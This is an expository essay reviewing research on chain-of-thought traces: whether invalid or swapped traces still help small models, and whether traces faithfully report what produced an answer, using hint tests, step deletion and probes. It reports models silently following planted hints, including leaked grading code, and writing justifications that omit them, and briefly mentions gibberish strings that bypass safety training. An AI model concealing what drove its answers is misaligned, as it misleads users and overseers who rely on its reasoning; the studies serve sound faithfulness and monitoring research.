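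Dots did not seem to replace chains in which each step needs the result of the one before, as the argument from depth would lead us to expect. The next token is already certain to be a dot, so writing it passes no result to later steps. A row of dots therefore allows more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

In 2024, Goyal and colleagues gave models a pause token with no meaning of its own. The token improved performance when it was included in both pretraining and fine-tuning, though the best number of pauses varied with the task.

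### Mazes with somebody else's trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used traces that look like reasoning but belong to the wrong problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the cell n with the lowest

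f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h(n) is its horizontal plus vertical distance from the goal. The trace records every cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can replay it and detect any illegal move.

One group of models was trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct paths and traces. Another was trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces swapped between problems. A third was trained on the paths without traces. All the training mazes in the table came from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the model produced a legal path to the goal.

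| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also make mazes without loops, while the drunkard's walk produces open caves. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces and far better than those trained without traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained on a looser kind of maze, the swapped traces gave a much larger advantage. On the drunkard's walk caves, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, while the model trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

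This is strong evidence that a trace can be useful without being sound, but why the swapped traces help is less clear. A training trace from another maze contains no partial results for the maze in question, so training on it would not teach the model to store such results there. The model may use the long trace much as other models use dots, or it may learn general facts about grids from the traces during training. Comparing the swapped traces with equally long rows of dots would help separate these explanations.

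Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on a consistent pattern in the traces. They trained further models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces but recovered as the swapped proportion approached 100%.

Further training with outcome rewards raised the accuracy of the model trained on swapped traces from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but none of its traces became valid. The model trained on correct traces of looser mazes also became more accurate on mazes of that kind, going from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on correct Wilson traces improved without this loss, so outcome rewards do not always make traces less sound.

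The lengths of the traces are also evidence against the idea that these models simply run A\*. On Wilson mazes, a model trained on correct traces wrote longer traces when A\* needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on the looser mazes, which it had not seen in training. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar model that failed on grids with no walls around the start or the goal. A\* needs very few steps on these grids, but the model often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it reached its length limit.

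### Wrong traces and wrong answers in ordinary language

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tried something similar with models that had already learned ordinary language. Each question came with a passage of text, and each trace had two parts: the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. One question asked where else a man worked while he had a university job in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace gave the question's type as overlap in time and stated that he had worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gave the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but was still followed by the right answer.

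The table gives the accuracy of the final answers after training. CoTemp is about events that overlap in time, MARCO consists of real search queries, and bAbI contains simple puzzles about short stories.

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
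| MARCO, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers, and in their results correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three. Traces of either kind raised accuracy by more than four points over having no trace in only one comparison. The traces may not need to be correct simply because the models can answer about as well without them.

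The models trained on incorrect traces also wrote traces that were less incorrect than their training data. On CoTemp, the two smaller models trained on wrong facts still picked out the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases. On MARCO, they did so more often than the models trained on correct traces. The figure fell to zero only on bAbI.

In another part of the study, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces usually gave the best answers, while models trained on the short, correct two-part traces gave the worst. Human readers had the opposite preference, rating the two-part traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand the conclusion and R1's traces 3.31. Traces that help a model learn can therefore be rather poor explanations for people.

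Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models on solutions whose final answers were wrong as well. A larger model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then compared training on each set with training on correct solutions written by people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 17% accuracy after training on the human solutions, 19% on the wrong-answer solutions and 23% on the right-answer ones. On easier school problems, the figures were 29%, 40% and 38%, in the same order.

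The steps may still have mattered, because a solution with a wrong answer may contain only one slip. Chandra and colleagues closely examined ten such solutions and found only minor problems in six, whereas four of ten right-answer solutions from the same model were fundamentally flawed. Style seems to matter too, since accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% when the larger model rephrased the human solutions so that they read more like text the smaller model would produce.

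They also had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the right-answer solutions. The Gemma model scored 18% when these flawed solutions made up 25% of the mixture, 14% at 50%, and 8% at 100%. It had scored 12% before any of this training. Some of the drop in scores may come from the wrong answers, since all the flawed solutions ended in one. But the experiment suggests that models can learn from traces with scattered errors and do much worse when the errors are everywhere.

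### Swapped and shuffled traces in iGSM

School arithmetic is a better test of whether a model needs a trace, because problems can require more operations than a model can perform in one pass. Besides the model trained only on valid traces, Puduppully and colleagues trained iGSM models on corrupted traces and without traces. All the models had 12 layers and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Always answering 0 would score about 15%.

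| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

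The model trained without traces shows roughly how much these small transformers learn to do without writing out steps. It solved every problem of up to four operations, 96.9% of those with six, 58.2% of those with ten, and 24.7% of those with 15. Limited depth is a natural explanation for the drop, although a model that sees only answers also has less to learn from during training.

The model with swapped traces answered 81.7% of the problems in the first column correctly, even though it wrote traces that belonged to other problems. The model with no traces answered 87.6% correctly. Most of these problems are short, and the swapped traces lowered accuracy more on the longer ones. At ten operations, the model with swapped traces scored 36.6%, more than 20 points below the model with none. This result shows that a model can do well on easy problems despite writing an irrelevant trace, but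 it gives no reason to think that the trace helped.

On the mazes, by contrast, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas longer iGSM problems need more operations in sequence. That may be why swapped traces carried over to unfamiliar mazes but not to longer arithmetic problems. It doesn't explain why they helped on familiar mazes and hurt on familiar arithmetic. The maze traces are much longer, which leaves more room for parallel computation, but neither experiment tests whether this caused the difference.

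The shuffled traces are better evidence that a trace can be useful without being sound. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each valid trace, producing text like "= so 18 ; Def eum w". The models learned to begin with a similar jumbled block and then continue in normal sentences. None of their traces passed the checks. But the model trained with 30% of the sentences shuffled answered 74.9% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 24.7% for the model with no traces. A second training run gave 69.4%.

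However, the shuffling keeps the names and values from the opening sentences, so later steps can still use them, and it leaves the later sentences intact. The first calculations in a trace also tend to be simple enough for the model to do in one pass, so it can work out an early value, write it somewhere in the jumbled text and use it afterwards. The model therefore seems to depend on the trace for partial results, much as the model in the pens example depends on its false 11. The experiment shows that the steps don't all have to read as a derivation, but it doesn't show that their content is irrelevant.

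The losses grew on longer problems. At 20 operations, the model with 30% shuffling scored 43.5%, well above the 18.0% of the model with no traces but about half the score of the model trained on valid traces. At this length, the model with 50% shuffling did no better than the one with no traces. The models with 75% and 100% shuffling mostly failed to finish their output on longer problems, so their near-zero scores don't measure how well they could calculate.

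Shuffling a nominal 10% had no clear effect at any length. The shuffled block actually contained 21% of the tokens on average, because whole sentences had to be shuffled. The two-point lead over valid traces at 23 operations is not meaningful, since two runs with valid traces differed by ten points at that length.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question did not need. It scored only 86.5% at 15 operations, but at 23 it scored 68.7%, and a second run scored 67.0%. The three models trained on the usual valid traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5% at 23 operations. Unnecessary steps may give a model more practice at long calculations, provided that the steps are true.

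### Traces as additions to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues offer a different account of why traces help. They suggest that a trace may work as a learned addition to the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA for which

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)),

where LLM(x) is the model's output when given x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training would then teach the model a function

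PA = f_θ(T, LLM),

which supplies a helpful addition for each task. The addition would not have to mean anything to people. In support, they cite strings of gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training when someone adds them to a request. They also suggest that the extra text might help by making an unfamiliar problem more like those the model has trained on.

They call this idea speculative. The inequality by itself is compatible with the view that models reason through their traces, since it holds for any useful trace, including a sound one. The distinctive claim is that the added text need not be a derivation. The maze and dot results support this claim, but the iGSM results suggest a limit to it. At 23 operations, the model trained on valid traces was right 58.0% of the time, while the one trained on swapped traces did hardly better than a program that always answers 0.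 If a calculation is too long for one pass, the added text has to contain partial results in some form. A sound derivation is one such form, and in iGSM, training on sound derivations carried over to longer problems much better than training on heavily corrupted ones.

All these models are small compared with the ones that most people use. The iGSM models had 124 million parameters, and Chandra and colleagues tested no model with more than nine billion. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on the mazes and got largely similar results. Puduppully and colleagues say that their own results do not justify direct conclusions about frontier models.

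Prior language training may be a more important difference than size. The maze and iGSM models started with no knowledge of language, so a word in their traces had only the meaning that the training examples gave it. A large model first learns from a vast amount of human writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this encourages it to use words in its traces roughly as people do, because that is how it learned to predict them. To store the 12 pens, such a model would most naturally write "12". The researchers add that heavy training for correct answers could weaken this tendency. The small models show that a transformer can rely on a trace that fails as a derivation, but not how often a large model relies on one.

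## Whether a trace reports what produced the answer

A reader cannot tell from a trace alone whether the model used it to produce the answer, and asking the model how it got its answer only produces more text with the same problem. Researchers have developed three kinds of test to check whether a model used its trace.

In a *hint test*, researchers add a clue to the question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is 9." If the model answers the pens problem with 10 without the clue and 9 with it, the clue changed the answer, so a faithful trace should mention it. In an *intervention*, researchers edit the trace, for example by changing the 12 pens to 20, and check whether the answer changes to match. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict information, such as the model's eventual answer, from the model's internal activity. If a probe can predict the 10 before the model has written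 anything about boxes, the answer may already be determined by that point.

These tests have different limits. A hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. An intervention can show that the answer depends on the words of the trace, but not that those words accurately describe what the model did. The imagined model that writes 11 when the total is 12 would pass an intervention test, because changing its 11 changes its answer. A probe may find information that the model holds but doesn't use.

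Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into three requirements. Each step should be causally relevant, so that altering it can alter the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior motive. The trace should be complete, disclosing every critical cause, though it need not record every internal computation. Hint tests mainly measure completeness, while interventions measure relevance and dependence.

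### Hint tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct choice was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. When the letter was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it and never mentioned the pattern.

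The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 planted six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

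Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 35,900 attempts, or 29%. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5% of cases and hints that appealed to a user's opinion in 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the responses that followed them, so someone who reads only the responses will miss most of the acknowledgments in the traces.

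These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, by Chua and Evans, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues found 39%. The two studies used some different cues, but that may not fully explain the gap. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

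Newer models still follow hints. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. They planted a wrong answer in the text around the question. Their score is

Δ = (rate of following the hint without acknowledging it) − (rate of choosing that answer with no hint).

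GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, silently switching to the planted answer on 38% of the questions it could usually get right. The lowest rate was 3%, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B.

For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Gemini models, developers release only summaries of the traces, so the test can miss a hint that the raw trace mentioned but the summary left out. The two lowest scores belong to open models, so summarising may account for part of the difference.

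### When the hint is correct

Hints that point to wrong answers provide poor evidence about traces that end in correct answers. A model that silently follows a wrong hint has to justify a wrong answer, which it can't do with sound reasoning, so a careful reader can find an error in the trace. When the hint is correct, the model can write a sound derivation and leave the hint out.

Models also seem to disclose correct hints less often than incorrect ones. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logical puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful hints. R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so it had not simply overlooked them.

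A replication of Chen and colleagues' test, posted online in 2026, found the same pattern in all thirty models it covered. The median gap in disclosure between wrong and correct hints was 34 percentage points, but the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Some of the gap came from the design of the test. Researchers can detect the influence of a correct hint only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without help. Excluding every question that the model solved unaided in any of five attempts reduced the gap to 19 points. On the full set, the gap was 21 points if any mention of the hint counted as disclosure, whether or not the trace relied on it. Most models also had only a few dozen usable questions with correct hints, and for the newest models the judge saw only summaries of their traces.

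Many of these omissions have an innocent explanation. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and resolving that conflict is a natural step to write down, while a correct hint creates no conflict to resolve. But R1's reduced rechecking shows that a hint can change what a model does without appearing in the trace. When the answer is correct, a trace that mentions no outside help is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

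### Editing and deleting steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard interventions on the trace. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, then asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer. The model clearly used the trace in one algebra problem, which stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. It correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

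The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer most of the science questions without a trace, which may be why the trace rarely changed its answers. Using dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy on any task, although it had in small models that researchers specially trained to use them. Rewording the trace made little difference. These results suggest that when the trace helped, it was because of its content.

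Lanham and colleagues warn that a trace that does not affect the answer is not necessarily unfaithful. Suppose a model silently multiplies 3 by 4, subtracts 2, and then writes down those two steps. Editing the text would not change the answer, but the original text would still accurately describe what the model did.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time. In one medical case, Claude Opus 4.6-R diagnosed a patient with cholesterol embolisation syndrome, citing among other things a raised count of certain white blood cells. It would almost always have given the same diagnosis without the sentence about the cell count. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any single sentence changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

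They call a step *necessary* if deleting it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if the model produces the same answer from that step alone. The table shows the percentages for some of their 16 models.

| Model and task | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of film reviews | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, school mathematics | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 1.4 | 90.9 |
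| DeepSeek-R1-70B, school mathematics | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini, sentiment of film reviews | 88.3 | 1.6 |

The models in the first three rows may still use their reasoning, because deleting a step can leave the answer unchanged when the trace is redundant. If a model solves the pens problem by multiplication and then again by counting, deleting either solution can leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. The model may also be able to work out a missing step from the question. Kimi-K2.5 answered 96% of the mathematics problems correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, so it depended on having a trace even though hardly any single step was necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding* and conclude that the content of the steps doesn't help, but redundancy would produce the same figures.

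The last row has the opposite problem. Each review has only two possible answers, so a coin toss would recover the original answer half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that o4-mini often gave no usable answer when it received an edited trace. If so, its high necessity score is partly an artefact, and so is the evidence that it reasons more genuinely than the others. For closed models such as o4-mini and GPT-5.4, the method can also test only the reasoning they show, not the raw trace.

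Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a measure that deals better with redundancy. They alter the numbers in a step slightly and record how far this changes the model's probability of giving its original answer. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is

TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

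Suppose a model ends its work on the pens problem by checking that 3 × 4 − 2 = 10. In this invented example, altering the check makes no difference when the earlier steps are intact, because they already give 10. When the earlier steps are altered, the correct check raises the probability of answering 10 from 0.1 to 0.9. The score is therefore ½ (0 + 0.8) = 0.4. The model could use the check, even though it was redundant when the earlier steps were intact. If the check raised the probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, the score would be 0.005, and Zhao and colleagues would call the step *decorative*.

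In the current version of their paper, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on competition mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps looked like careful self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the answers depend on only some of the steps in these traces, and those steps are scattered among the rest.

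### When the model settles on its answer

If a model settles on an answer partway through, the later steps can't have led to it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step. They found that models typically move from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which looked only at correct answers, also found that steps late in the trace have less influence. But Zhao and colleagues found that later steps matter more on average, so the pattern may depend on the task or on how influence is measured.

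*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace: using a probe, forcing the model to answer on the spot, and having a second model read the text and report whether it had indicated an answer yet. On relatively easy questions that mostly called for recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at more similar rates.

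Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improve. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was considerable even on hard questions. They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", which is a strong word, because a model may be confident early and still check its answer. They found that the text conceals the model's confidence, but this doesn't make its steps false.

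They also offer some evidence on the dispute over "aha" moments. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also recorded large shifts. These phrases therefore seem to be more than a verbal habit, although the evidence was inconsistent on whether they appeared at the same point as the shifts.

The contrast between recall and calculation also appears across languages. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026), four small models answered the same questions in eight languages, and the researchers then replaced one word of each trace with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this affected 4% of answers in English but 35% in Yoruba, which had far less training text. The models apparently answered from memory in English but had to rely on the trace in Yoruba. On reasoning questions, reliance on the trace did not rise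 in the same way when training text was scarcer. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the comparison covers a selected minority of the Yoruba answers.

Models can also lean towards an answer without a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. When they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no 99% of the time. In its trace, it correctly explained that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. When they reversed the question, it still said no 63% of the time. In one such trace, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

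They tested 4,834 pairs, and counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short trace. They acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts the model recalls, in which case each trace could accurately report the facts it recalled. But they also found that the leaning was already partly present in the model's internal activity before it wrote its first step. If the leaning decided the answers about the river, it also helped produce the correct one, and the sound geographical argument in that trace was not the full reason for it.

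### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with false ones. A trace is a short text about an enormous calculation, so it has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same traces. For one model, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of these cases, so many traces that omitted the hint still affected the answer.

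Their next argument rests on a measure called faithful@k. They sample many outputs for the same question and keep the n that follow the hint. If c of these mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen outputs mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten outputs mention the hint, for example, faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in visual markings, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the model's reasoning involves the professor every time but puts this into words only sometimes.

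The inference is weak. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A model that omits the hint 87% of the time can score nearly 0.9 on faithful@16, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if faithfulness occurred at random, the score would not rise steadily with more traces, and it would grow similarly for every kind of hint. But any chance above zero produces a steady rise, and the growth depends on the size of that chance. At 0.2% per trace, faithful@16 is only about 3%, which would look flat. Two different rates of disclosure would therefore explain both the rising curve and the flat one. A user also normally sees only one trace, so a mention in another trace doesn't help them.

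Their evidence on cause and effect is better. They took a trace that the model had written under the hint's influence but that did not mention the hint, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. The resulting change in the probability of the hinted answer is the *indirect effect*, the part of the hint's influence that passes through the trace. If the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.35, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum essay, similarly argues that such traces are often not pure rationalisations. The hint seems to push the reasoning towards an answer, and the reasoning then helps to produce that answer.

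Zaman and Srivastava are right that a disclosure rate of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of the traces are false or had no effect on the answer. But an indirect effect shows only that the trace had some influence. If a model argues for option C because a professor favoured C, the argument may well help lead it to C, but a reader would still be wrong about why it chose C. In a hint test, the model would have answered differently without the hint, so a good summary could not leave the hint out. Their automatic judge is another weakness, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results from the other tests did hold up, though, when they excluded every trace that contained the words of the hint.

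Hint tests may also not represent ordinary reasoning well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that without a cue, a model's traces typically contained at least one step that durably changed its chance of success by 0.1 or more, but most traces contained no such step when the prompt included a cue. A model given an answer has less need to work one out, so its trace may be less faithful than it would be on the same question without the hint.

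### From the trace to the reasoning behind it

These experiments provide real examples of some of the combinations that the first section assumed for imagined models. One is a sound account that is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not a full account of what it had done.

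A trace can also be faithful but unsound. When Lanham and colleagues' model reasoned from the false 20% to a wrong percentage, the false step helped produce that answer. A false step can help produce a correct answer too if a later mistake cancels it, as in the 11 − 1 trace.

Barez and colleagues also describe traces that are neither sound nor faithful. A model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it is 13, then use 13 a few lines later to add up the sides, without mentioning the change. The trace is unsound because the 13 doesn't follow from anything before it. It is unfaithful because the model must have got the 13 by some process it didn't write down, and that process may have been good. The same doubt applies to the illogical shortcuts in competition mathematics, because the model may have had better grounds for its answer than it wrote down, or may merely have remembered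 the answer.

Barez and colleagues list soundness among the criteria they describe as jointly necessary for a faithful trace. But they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second statement is right if faithfulness means reporting what led to the answer, since a trace that corrected the model's bad reasoning would be less faithful than one that included it.

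Whether a trace is sound is therefore evidence of whether the model's reasoning was sound only to the extent that the trace faithfully reports that reasoning.

It follows that the share of correct answers with unsound traces is not the share that came from unsound reasoning. Call the first share u. Let a be the probability that the reasoning was unsound when the trace is unsound, and b the probability that it was unsound when the trace is sound. The share of correct answers that came from unsound reasoning is then

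u·a + (1 − u)·b.

If every trace were faithful, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and the two shares would be equal. Suppose instead that u is 20% and a is 0.6. If b is 0.05, unsound reasoning produced 16% of the correct answers, which is less than u. If b is 0.2, it produced 28%. Checking the steps more carefully would give a better estimate of u, but it would not help estimate a or b.

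## Relying on a correct answer whose stated reasons are bad

Someone who gets an answer from a model usually can't examine how the model reached it. She has the answer, perhaps a trace or a summary, and whatever she knows about the model's record. If the stated reasons are bad, she has to decide whether to believe the answer anyway. Philosophers have long argued about the more general question of whether a belief can be justified when the believer can't give a good reason for it.

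### Reliable sources

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or how it works. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about optics.

Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to good reasons for it. Laurence BonJour defended this view with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such a power exists. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour considers the belief irrational, because Norman himself has no reason to hold it.

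Most users of a language model have better grounds for their beliefs than Norman has for his. A user who knows that a model has answered nearly all questions of some kind correctly has a reason of her own to believe its next answer, even if the model's stated reasons are poor. Reliabilists and internalists can both accept that her belief is justified. They disagree about whether a user is justified in trusting a reliable model when she knows nothing about its record.

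Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models can be reliable sources but argues that knowledge also requires understanding the reasons. On this account, models pass on information that people have already justified, and users who settle for correct results gradually stop understanding them. The claim about models fits poorly with recent mathematics, since nobody had solved the unit distance problem before OpenAI's model did. The concern about users holds up better. Someone who learns only that a theorem is true can't adapt its proof to another problem, and a bad proof won't help them.

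A faulty calculator is a test of these views. Suppose someone enters the fraction 16/64, and the calculator displays 1/4 with the explanation "Cancel the 6s." The answer is correct, but striking out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify fractions. Suppose also that the calculator has given thousands of correct answers, nearly all with explanations as bad as this one.

If a calculator simplifies fractions correctly but explains its answers as cancelling shared digits, whether the owner can rely on it depends on how it produces the answers. If an ordinary circuit does the arithmetic and a separate chip picks the explanations, the owner can ignore the explanations and rely on the answers. But if the calculator does cancel digits, it will turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A long record of correct answers on varied fractions rules this out, but a record of only 16/64 and 19/95 would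 not, because cancelling digits happens to give the right answer for both. The false explanation is therefore a reason to doubt the answers only to the extent that it might describe how the calculator works, and a good enough record can remove that doubt.

Unlike this calculator, language models produce traces that are sometimes sound and sometimes not, and their answers are wrong more often when the trace is unsound. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on 15-operation problems was 98.8% overall but 41% when the trace was invalid, so a user who notices an invalid trace can no longer rely on the 98.8% figure.

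Deciding which type of process to judge an answer by is an instance of what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. Any belief comes from many types of process at once, such as "asking this model", "asking this model a long question" and "asking this model a long question and getting an invalid trace", and these can differ greatly in reliability. It makes sense to use the narrowest type for which there is enough data to estimate reliability. A bad trace should therefore usually lower a user's confidence in the answer, unless she can check the answer some other way or knows that the quality of the model's traces has little to do with its accuracy.

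### Right by luck

A justified belief can be true by luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used such cases to argue that justified true belief is not always knowledge. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

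The 11 − 1 trace can put a reader in Smith's position. Suppose Ann hasn't seen the pens puzzle and relies on the trace for the facts. She reads that there were 11 pens and that the teacher gave one away, and concludes that 10 are left. She is right only because two errors cancelled. Ben doesn't read the trace and believes the answer because the model has solved thousands of similar puzzles. His belief doesn't depend on the false 11, so he avoids Ann's mistake.

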